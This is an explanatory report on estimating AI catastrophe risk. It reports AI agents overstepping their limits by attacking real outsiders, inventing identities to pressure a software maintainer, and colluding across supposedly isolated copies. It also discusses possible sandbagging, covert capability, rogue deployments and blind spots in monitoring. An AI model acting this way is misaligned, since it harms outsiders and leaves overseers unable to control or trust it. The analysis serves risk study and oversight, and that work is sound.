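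Casper expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. An attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model would refute this. To test the prediction, someone has to define "poorly safeguarded" before the attack, because afterwards any model that helped a terrorist will look poorly safeguarded. Investigators also have to find out which model the attacker used. A developer may have logs of conversations with a closed model, but an attacker can run an open-weight model on a private computer and delete the evidence.

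Casper also says in the interview that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, a claim evaluators can test. His statement that "something's eventually going to happen" can't be refuted because it has no deadline.

The predictions about the first major attack can't be tested until one happens. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian terrorist group, described using AI to make bombs more lethal, but that such cases had not yet reached the scale of the mass-casualty attacks AI safety experts warn about. The predictions also concern how the first attack happens, so even nine correct ones would be little help in estimating how many attacks to expect each year, which an estimate of expected harm also needs.

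## Loss-of-control risk from autonomy and propensity tests

In the risk models described so far, a person decides to attack and uses AI to do it. In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI system itself takes the harmful action, against the intentions of its developers or users. Jackson and colleagues point out that the usual frameworks for cyber risk don't account for this, because their designers had human attackers in mind. The formula of attempts × success × harm still applies, but a modeller has to estimate the numbers differently.

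There are no would-be attackers to count, so the number of attempts becomes the number of opportunities a model gets, multiplied by how often it takes one. Success depends on the model's ability to do harm unnoticed and on whether the oversight around it fails. That gives five factors:

$$E[H] = n \times t \times c \times m \times h$$

Here $n$ is the number of opportunities a year, meaning tasks in which the model has access to something it could damage. The tendency $t$ is the share of those tasks in which it tries. The ability $c$ is the chance that it can do the harm without giving itself away, $m$ is the chance that monitoring, access limits and human review then fail to stop it, and $h$ is the average harm. With invented numbers:

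- 100 million agent tasks a year × 1% with access to something important = 1 million opportunities
- 1 million × a tendency of 1 in 100,000 = 10 attempts
- 10 × 20% ability × 5% oversight failure = 0.1 successes a year
- 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million a year

Propensity evaluations provide evidence about $t$. Autonomy evaluations, which test how long and complex a task a model can finish by itself, provide evidence about $c$. A developer can count $n$ from its own records. It can estimate $m$ by staging harmless misbehaviour and measuring how much of it the monitors miss, but the test may cover only part of the oversight. Anthropic revised its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that its testers had challenged only one key component of a monitoring system.

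The number of opportunities can grow very quickly as companies hand more work to agents, and expected harm grows with it even if no test score changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's odd claim that Mythos Preview was both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Growth in opportunities helps explain this. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but is three times as able to do harm unnoticed and gets four times as many tasks. Expected harm is then 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 times as high.

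### Counting what agents did

Testers often look for harmful tendencies in simulations. In case studies by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. Such studies show that a behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work, because the testers built the scenarios to examine that kind of failure.

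In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally obtained a count of unsanctioned actions by AI agents on the real internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

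The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. But two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine runs must all have been of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
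| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The 8.2% is therefore the rate for AISI's mixture of models, not for any one of them. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had stayed the same, there would have been about 26 such runs.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent runs the data are worth:

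$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (g-1)\rho}$$

where $g$ is the number of runs in each connected group and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If the runs came in groups of seven with a correlation of 0.5, the 122 would be worth about 30, and the interval would widen to roughly 3–23%. Counting the 19 actions separately would be worse, because most of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

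Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on the same day. The behaviour is therefore not just a quirk of AISI's exercise, though its frequency there may be.

### Why the 8% does not carry over to ordinary use

AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to avoid actions against outsiders. AISI can't tell how far the agents thought the situation was fictional, and it warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

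Multiplying 8.2% by the 100 million tasks in the earlier example would give 8.2 million incidents a year, which is absurd. A modeller needs a separate rate for each kind of situation:

$$t = \sum_k w_k\, t_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of real tasks done in situation $k$, and $t_k$ is the tendency in that situation. Suppose 1 task in 100,000 resembles AISI's exercise and the model misbehaves in 21% of those, producing 210 incidents a year. The other tasks would add about 100 incidents if their rate were one in a million, but 1,000 if it were one in 100,000. AISI's exercise doesn't estimate the rate on those other tasks or the share of real tasks that resemble the exercise.

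The real rate of misbehaviour in a given situation can also be higher than the tested rate. Models may recognise tests and behave better in them, and an agent that works inside a company for months will meet situations no tester thought of.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than absolute rates. AISI (2026) later reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of 4.6. If the simulation exaggerates both models' tendencies by the same factor, the ratio is still correct even though both percentages are wrong. The ratio is unreliable, however, if one model is better at telling a simulation from real life.

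### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations. That is one in 47,000 runs, with a 95% interval from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. This looks far more reassuring than AISI's rate, which is almost 4,000 times as high.

The two rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted breaches of organisations while AISI counted any unsanctioned action against outsiders, and their denominators also differ. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked Anthropic which period, models and kinds of evaluation the 141,006 runs cover, and whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. If only 1,000 of the runs gave the model any route to an outside organisation, the rate among those runs is 0.3%, or 141 times the rate across all runs. One missed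 incident would raise the rate by a third.

The incidents also provide evidence about $m$. The first letter from Rep. Casar's office describes models hacking companies without Anthropic's knowledge, so oversight failed at least at first in all three cases. At AISI, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July and general security monitoring raised the alarm on the 28th. AISI stopped everything within an hour, but the maintainer, not AISI, had kept the malicious code out. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. A modeller can't calculate a failure rate for oversight from these incidents, because any incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the count.

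### Failures in many copies at once

The July attack on Hugging Face involved far more agents. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had been exchanging messages. If each agent had decided independently, at the 8% rate from AISI's exercise, about 100 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. The attack therefore counts as one event with a shared cause, not 700 incidents, and it doesn't show that an OpenAI agent has a 58% tendency to attack.

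Copies of a model share the same parameters and often the same instructions, so a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all, whereas human attackers differ from one another. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance a year of serious misbehaviour. On average, one copy misbehaves each year, whether or not the copies are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63% chance a year that at least one misbehaves, and more than a few almost never do. If they share a single cause, there is a 0.1% chance a year that all 1,000 misbehave together, and otherwise none do.

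A shared cause can increase the expected harm even though the average number of misbehaving copies stays the same. If copies can help each other, so that twice as many do four times the damage, the shared cause makes the expected harm about 500 times as high. Oversight that can deal with one misbehaving agent may also be unable to deal with 1,000 at once.

Because copies of a model can misbehave for the same reason, developers should test many different situations rather than repeat a few. Suppose one situation in 10,000 triggers misbehaviour in every copy. With 10,000 runs, testing 100 situations 100 times each has a 1% chance of including such a situation, compared with 63% for testing 10,000 different situations once each.

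Agents can also pass bad behaviour to one another after release, as AISI's agents did by leaving materials behind. A test that starts every run from a clean state can't measure this spread. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that the risk will grow as companies give agents longer memories and access to more of each other's work. It found that only Anthropic's Mythos report explicitly discussed the problem for a particular model.

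Incidents also lead developers to change their systems. OpenAI tightened its isolation, network access and permissions after the July incident and paused its largest planned training run of one kind, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An estimate of $m$ from July would therefore already be out of date.

### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

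Anthropic's Risk Report is the most detailed published attempt to put such a chain together. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic released the 186-page report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, and raised its grade for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. The argument covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally.

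In Anthropic's scenario, a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so raises the risk of serious harm later. This makes $h$ very hard to estimate, because the first effect of the tampering is a change in some other risk, and nobody can count the deaths or financial losses until much later, if at all.

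*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a blog post, lists eight ways misaligned models could cause harm. Models might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. They might plant flaws in code or training data that help later models, or run without permission inside or outside the company. They might also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

For harm along these pathways, Anthropic separates known misalignment from two kinds of severe misalignment that it might have missed. Pervasive misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment only with particular ones. For each kind, Anthropic multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and the chance that safeguards fail. The table gives the grades.

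| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stops it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No grade | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with existence (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

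Claim 1 supports most of the others. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Tests can examine parts of this claim. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview had sections on opaque reasoning, secret keeping and the ability to act carefully. But Anthropic also uses the claim to argue that certain kinds of misbehaviour probably aren't happening, since nobody has seen them.

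How far a clean record should reassure anyone depends on how likely the checks were to find a problem. If $q$ is the chance of misalignment before the checks and $d$ is the chance that the checks would have found it, the chance after a clean result is

$$q' = \frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

If a model has a 2% chance of being misaligned, a clean result from a check that catches 80% of misaligned models lowers that chance to 0.4%, or to 1.4% if the check catches only 30%. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has questioned whether Anthropic's checks on Mythos Preview would have detected a coherently misaligned model, though it thought models of that level unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This dispute is about $d$, the share of misaligned models that the checks catch, and a clean result can't settle it. Developers can estimate $d$ only by running their checks on models they have deliberately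 made misaligned, which may be easier to catch than a model that became misaligned by itself.

**Claim 2**, on known misalignment, rests mostly on observation. Anthropic has seen concerning behaviour but judges that its models were trying too hard to do their assigned tasks and had no hidden aims. It admits that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of AISI's incident, which contained the most serious published example involving Mythos 5, when it published the report.

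**Claim 3**, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, rests on both tests and argument. Anthropic has not seen such misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the resulting behaviour was not subtle. Anthropic also argues that such behaviour is unlikely to appear after release if it never appeared in training, and that its alignment assessment is robust to models recognising tests. The argument from deliberately misaligned models seems weak to the blog post's author, and Anthropic has had less confidence in it since the Hugging Face attack.

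**Claim 4** applies the same reasoning to context-dependent misalignment, where the reasoning is weaker because the behaviour appears less often. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. It gives no numbers for the steps in this bottleneck argument.

**Claim 5** is that safeguards would probably stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment. For reversible harm, the reasoning has four steps: a misbehaving model would make many attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then fix the problem. Anthropic offers evidence for each step, but the conclusion can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four have a 41% chance of being true. At 95% each,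 the chance is 81%.

Repeated attempts make detection more likely, but less so when the monitoring has a blind spot. If monitors have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, ten independent attempts give them an 89% chance of catching at least one. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitors can't see this kind of behaviour at all, the chance of catching at least one falls to 80% after ten attempts and never rises above 90%, however many there are. For irreversible harm, such as a model copying itself outside the company, catching the tenth attempt may be too late. Anthropic treats those cases separately and still expects its safeguards to work. It rates external use as less risky because it expects less external use, and of a more conservative kind.

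Safeguards can also fail because they aren't running. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the same August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in filters against biological misuse that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Those filters protect against human misuse, but monitors of AI behaviour can have gaps too. A monitor that misses 1% of bad actions when it runs, but doesn't run on a tenth of the traffic, misses 10.9% overall.

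In **Claim 6**, Anthropic says it thinks safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent the harm if a model had unknown pervasive misalignment. The report also doesn't grade the harm itself, so this part of the total depends almost entirely on Claim 3.

**Claims 7 and 8** cover the remaining risks. Anthropic argues that it has thought carefully about the pathways and that its eight include all those it could think of. It also considers deliberately engineered misalignment unlikely, because inserting it undetected would be difficult and few people would have a motive. Neither claim rests on a test, and the blog post calls both arguments unsatisfying.

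### What "low" means

Nobody can multiply the grades in Anthropic's table, because they have no set numerical values. Suppose the harm column gives the chance of a catastrophe if nothing intervenes. For known misalignment, multiplying the two "low" grades gives 1% if "low" means 10%, and 0.01% if it means 1%.

The change from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret. An article carried by Webull reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" to be more cautious. A reader therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's estimate of the risk doubled, rose tenfold or stayed the same.

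It is reasonable to describe some of the factors in words rather than numbers. No one knows how often new models have undetected misalignment, so a figure such as 0.3% might only be a guess that looks precise. But Anthropic could publish the share of agent activity it monitors, the share of staged misbehaviour its monitors catch, and the time it takes to respond. Outsiders could then calculate part of the chain and check it the following year.

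### Safety cases and how far to trust them

A set of claims supported by evidence is close to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. The one by Clymer's team, described earlier, is easier to quantify because it concerns human misuse, and paid testers can measure how long safeguards delay a person. A safety case for loss of control has to cover a model that might behave differently when it matters than it does in tests.

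Developers also differ in which uses they assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight. Anthropic's August argument is mostly about internal use. The 2026 incidents all happened during testing, so an assessment that began only at release would have missed them.

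Doubts accumulate in an argument with many parts. If someone is 95% sure of each of eight claims, the chance that all eight are true is 66% if the claims are independent. It can be anywhere from 60% to 95% if they aren't. Covert capability would undermine several of Anthropic's claims together, which keeps the chance that all are true nearer the top of that range but makes the failures worse when they come. A false claim doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself, so the next step is to ask how large the risk would be if the argument were wrong:

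$$R = v\,r + (1-v)\,R_0$$

Here $v$ is the confidence that the argument is sound, $r$ is the risk if it is, and $R_0$ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose a safety case gives a yearly risk of 0.01%, and its readers are 95% confident in the argument but would put the risk at 10% if the argument is unsound. Their estimate should be 0.51%, about 50 times the figure in the safety case. Lowering $r$ would hardly change this estimate, but raising $v$ from 95% to 99% would cut it to 0.11%.

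Outside reviewers can raise or lower that confidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible," and published an internal review and one by METR alongside it. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also read five passages that the public version leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a different chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 report, on AI automating research, and concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its finding of very low risk.

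METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also assesses several companies at once, drawing on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It groups the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to $c$, $t$ and $m$. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that agents working inside these companies were both able and motivated to begin a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without people's knowledge or permission. This is consistent with Anthropic's "low", because a minimal rogue deployment is far from a catastrophe. But it weakens any argument that relies on models being unable or unwilling to take the first step, so the case for low risk depends more on oversight.

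Readers without that access have to trust the company's selection of evidence. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose, and considers the report moderately good news, assuming the company isn't silently omitting the worst. An outside reviewer with access to the logs could check that assumption. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has rules on how external reviewers are chosen and what access they get.

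## Methods from terrorism, catastrophe and insurance modelling

Engineers, security analysts and insurers were estimating rare, large harms long before AI companies had to. Each method needs different inputs, and some of those inputs don't exist yet for AI.

### Reactor accidents

According to Jackson and colleagues, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. These methods combine the probabilities of component failures, human errors and outside events to estimate the probability of accidents that are too rare to estimate from past cases. Murray and colleagues borrowed two of the nuclear industry's tools, expert elicitation and Monte Carlo simulation, for their AI risk models.

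For AI, the list of possible failures is much harder to write, partly because a language model can give a wrong answer that looks right. The error from an incomplete list depends on how likely the missing failures are. Suppose analysts list ten routes to an accident, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, for a total of about 1 in 10,000. If they missed an eleventh route with the same chance, the true risk is 10% higher than their estimate. If the missing route has a chance of 1 in 1,000, the true risk is 11 times their estimate.

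### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

In 2004, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave 50 urban areas $675 million to prepare for terrorism, and critics complained that it had not divided the money according to risk. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), RAND proposed this definition:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{damage} \mid \text{attack}) \times E[\text{damage} \mid \text{damaging attack}]$$

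RAND calls the three terms threat, vulnerability and consequence. An analyst has to specify the target, the kind of attack, the kind of damage and the period. Suppose there is a 1% chance a year that someone bombs a certain stadium, a 30% chance that the bomb kills anyone, and an average of 200 deaths if it does. The risk is 0.6 deaths a year.

This is almost the same as attempts × success × harm. Each term also corresponds to a way of lowering the risk. Police work reduces the threat, barriers reduce the vulnerability and emergency services reduce the consequences. For AI-enabled hacking, the equivalents are account bans, software patches and backups.

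The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework", which leaves open whether to multiply the three terms. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the product ignores correlations between them. Suppose half of a country's ports have guards. Attackers never try the guarded ports, where they would succeed 10% of the time. Each unguarded port has a 20% chance of being attacked each year, and those attacks succeed 90% of the time. Multiplying the average threat (10%) by the average vulnerability (50%) gives a 5% annual chance of a successful attack per port. The true average is 9%, because attackers choose the ports where they expect to succeed.

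### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

DHS used a more elaborate method to rank 28 pathogens by the risk that terrorists would use them. Dozens of experts estimated the chance that terrorists would choose each target, choose each pathogen, obtain it and so on. An event tree combined these probabilities with computer models of how diseases spread.

At DHS's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the department's bioterrorism risk assessment. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), it criticised mathematical mistakes and models far more detailed than the data could support. Five of the reviewers also objected, in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices as they would to earthquakes.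 They argued that this method would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities both to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing planes.

An assessment can underestimate the harm from terrorism if it treats the attackers' choice of target and weapon as random. The small probability of each combination isn't the problem, because the assessment adds up all the combinations. Suppose terrorists can choose among 1,000 combinations, of which 999 would kill 10 people and one would kill 3,000. An attack kills about 13 people on average if every combination is equally likely, but 3,000 if the attackers know which one is deadliest and choose it.

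DHS (2008) replied that its experts had already considered how terrorists think. It also argued that assuming terrorists always pick the deadliest option is worst-case planning, because even the government's own models can't always predict which option that is. Both sides have a point. If attackers in the example have a 10% chance of identifying the deadliest combination, and otherwise choose at random, an attack kills about 310 people on average.

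The dispute matters here because an AI model might raise that 10%. If it rose to 50%, the average would be about 1,500 deaths, even though no attack had become easier to carry out. An evaluation that tests only laboratory or hacking skills would miss this increase.

### Attackers who do research

Attackers may also use the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who avoids the attacks that defenders rank as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. They also describe an attacker who is unsure what will work and chooses whichever attack the defenders think most likely to succeed, which makes any ranking self-fulfilling. A developer that publishes a list of the attacks its model helps with most could prompt either response.

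Another of their examples shows that keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. The table shows the expected deaths, depending on whether the attacker can find out beforehand if plan B would work.

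| Defence | Attacker can't check plan B | Attacker can check plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong against A | 600,000 | 612,000 |
| Strong against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Moderate against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who can't check whether a plan would work will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. If the attacker can check, they will switch to A whenever B would fail, and the defender does better by splitting the money between the two. Being able to check raises the attacker's overall chance of success from 60% to 72%. An AI model that was good only at telling people whether their plans would work could therefore increase the risk and change the best defence.

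Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model such attackers with decision trees or game trees. Cox recommends a two-level calculation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence and then picks the defence that leaves the smallest loss. If nobody knows what the attacker can find out, the defender can pick the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the table, that is the moderate defence against both plans.

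These models replace the probability of each choice with assumptions about what attackers want and know. That seems worthwhile for ransomware gangs, who want money and whose methods are fairly well known. It is much less useful for a lone person who wants to start an epidemic. DHS made a similar point about terrorist organisations, whose aims are hard to express as a quantity to maximise.

### Catastrophe models

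Insurers use catastrophe models for storms, earthquakes and other events that can hit many customers at once. A model has four parts: a set of possible events with a yearly chance for each, the insured property exposed to each event, how vulnerable that property is, and the resulting loss. Here is a small invented model for an insurer that covers 1,000 companies against cyberattacks.

| Event | Chance per year | Companies exposed | Share hit | Loss per company hit | Total loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
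|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive worm | 0.5% | 1,000 | 50% | $4 million | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| Attack on a cloud provider | 1% | 500 | 80% | $1 million | $400 million | 1.5% |
| Attack through email software | 4% | 400 | 25% | $1 million | $100 million | 5.4% |
| Attack through a small supplier | 10% | 100 | 20% | $1 million | $20 million | 14.9% |

The last two columns form an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly probability of a loss above each size. For $400 million, the probability that either of the two largest events happens is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99, or 1.5%. (This counts single events and ignores years in which smaller ones add up.)

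The average loss is $20 million a year, so the insurer has to charge each customer at least $20,000. The curve helps the insurer decide how much money to hold. With $500 million, it could pay its claims in all but about one year in 200. But half of the average loss comes from the worm, the event whose probability has the least evidence behind it. If the worm's true chance were 0.1%, the average would be $12 million, and if it were 2%, the average would be $50 million.

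AI could change several columns of this table by making attacks more frequent, helping them hit a larger share of the exposed companies, or increasing exposure if many companies came to depend on the same AI model. An exceedance curve would also give a probability, which California's definition of catastrophic risk lacks. In this example, the chance of a loss above the law's $1 billion threshold is 0.5% a year.

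### Modelling terrorism after 2001

After 2001, insurers had very few large terrorist attacks to learn from, so modellers combined good data on consequences with expert guesses about frequency. Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a catastrophe modelling firm, built a model with 37 types of attack, from truck bombs to smallpox. RMS estimated the damage with detailed physical models and databases of buildings, their contents and where people are at different times. Experts supplied the probabilities, which RMS grouped into three outlooks.

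The choice of outlook changed some estimates by a much larger factor than others. According to RAND, the model's expected deaths ranged from 221 to 401 a year in New York and from 0.004 to 5 in Jersey City, just across the river.

The standard outlook for 2004 gave a 33% chance of at least one large al-Qaeda attack within a year. If that rate had lasted for ten years, the chance of no such attack would have been less than 2%, yet none happened in the United States. This doesn't prove that the figure was wrong, because the outlook covered only one year and security improved afterwards. But it does show that the model's detail about bombs and buildings did little to help estimate how often attacks would happen.

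RAND also compared the model with simple indicators. Population was hardly better than chance at estimating a city's share of the risk, but population multiplied by population density did nearly as well as an estimate built from the model. The test assumed that the true risk was within a factor of ten of the RMS figures, so it shows how well the indicators agree with the model, not with real attacks. RMS was also a partner in the RAND centre that published the study.

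Similarly, a combined benchmark score might rank AI models about as well as a detailed risk model does. But RAND points out that a simple indicator can't show how a particular countermeasure changes the risk, which a developer needs to know when choosing between safeguards.

### Cyber losses at many companies at once

For a single company, the most developed method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR). Its inputs are ranges for how often attackers act against the company, how likely they are to succeed and how much each successful attack costs. Monte Carlo simulation turns these into a range for the yearly loss. Like other cyber frameworks, FAIR assumes human attackers, and Jackson and colleagues note that it also can't represent a sudden improvement in attackers' tools.

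FAIR also doesn't show how losses accumulate across companies. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance a year of losing $1 million. Their total loss averages $20 million a year, the same as in the catastrophe model above. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $40 million, whereas the catastrophe model gives a 5.4% chance of losing at least $100 million. An insurer that only added up the individual estimates would charge the right price but could easily go bankrupt if the losses were correlated.

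Insurance specialists disagree about whether AI causes this kind of accumulation. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Actuarial Review*, one specialist says that language models don't hit a thousand organisations at once, but that an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 could start to have a similar effect. CyberCube, which sells cyber loss models, says in *Machine State of Mind* that AI risk shares single points of failure with cyber risk, and that AI can also do harm without an attacker, through false output when it is working as designed.

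Insurers may not know which losses they have agreed to cover. Many older policies didn't say whether they covered cyberattacks, and insurers call this "silent" cover. After the NotPetya worm, some insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck under its property policies, arguing that the attack was an act of war, but a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. CyberCube expects insurers to go through a similar process with AI. Until they do, a model of an insurer's AI losses has to include a guess about how courts will read the insurer's contracts.

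### What insurers offer for AI

AI companies have had trouble buying enough insurance, partly because insurers lack reliable data on past losses. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance for emerging AI risks as it might need to cover lawsuits. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead.

Data on smaller losses are starting to appear. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* mentions a lawsuit for at least $110 million against Google, whose AI search summaries allegedly defamed a solar company, and a ruling that Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had invented. It also gives an estimate of about $100 billion in direct damage from an AI catastrophe, but that figure comes from AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

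GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates in areas such as incident data, catastrophe models and standards. It treats catastrophes such as loss of control as a separate problem. Even a limit of several billion dollars would cover only a small part of the roughly $100 billion that Halstead and Righetti estimate a worst-case worm could have cost in 2017.

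### Asking insurers about disasters that haven't happened

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government adapt an exercise it already runs for terrorism. Under a law passed in 2002, the government pays most of the insured losses above a certain threshold from a terrorist attack. Every year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they would lose. *Dark Speculation* quotes the 2024 scenario, which placed a radioactive car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta and specified the wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider, which takes up to a week to restore service.

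This would be a cheap way to improve estimates of $h$, the harm from a successful attack. Carpenter's team puts the cost of the terrorism programme at $4–7 million a year and the response rate at 90% or more. Insurers also know things that AI developers don't, such as which customers rely on which cloud provider. In reply to possible doubts that the exercise could cope with a global catastrophe, the team argues that AI would often cause kinds of damage that insurers already think about, such as a cyberattack or an epidemic.

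However, the exercise counts only what insurance would pay. By Righetti's figures, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $23 trillion, but nearly all of that is the value placed on lives, which insurers would not have to pay.

It also doesn't estimate how likely the attack is. Carpenter's team argues that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but insurers who take a scenario as given can't reject it as implausible. *Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter also co-wrote, proposes a fuller version in which one group writes the scenarios and independent underwriters estimate both probability and damage. For an AI catastrophe, the underwriters would probably still have to get their probabilities from the same experts and forecasters whom other modellers ask.

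### Whether prices would carry information

An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risks it covers. LawAI argues that insurers therefore have reason to encourage safety and monitor customers, as car insurers do with training programmes and devices that track driving. This works well for cars because claims arrive every day, and it could soon work well for chatbot errors and small thefts by hackers for the same reason.

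Mistakes in pricing rare catastrophes take much longer to correct. Suppose the true chance of a $1 billion loss is 1% a year, so a fair premium is $10 million. An insurer that believes the chance is 0.1% can charge $1 million and take all the customers. It has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time it will look better run than its more careful rivals.

An insurer also cannot lose more money than it has. If a company with $2 billion covers a harm that would cost $100 billion and has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its expected loss is $2 million a year, while society's is $100 million. Its premium could therefore reflect only 2% of the expected harm.

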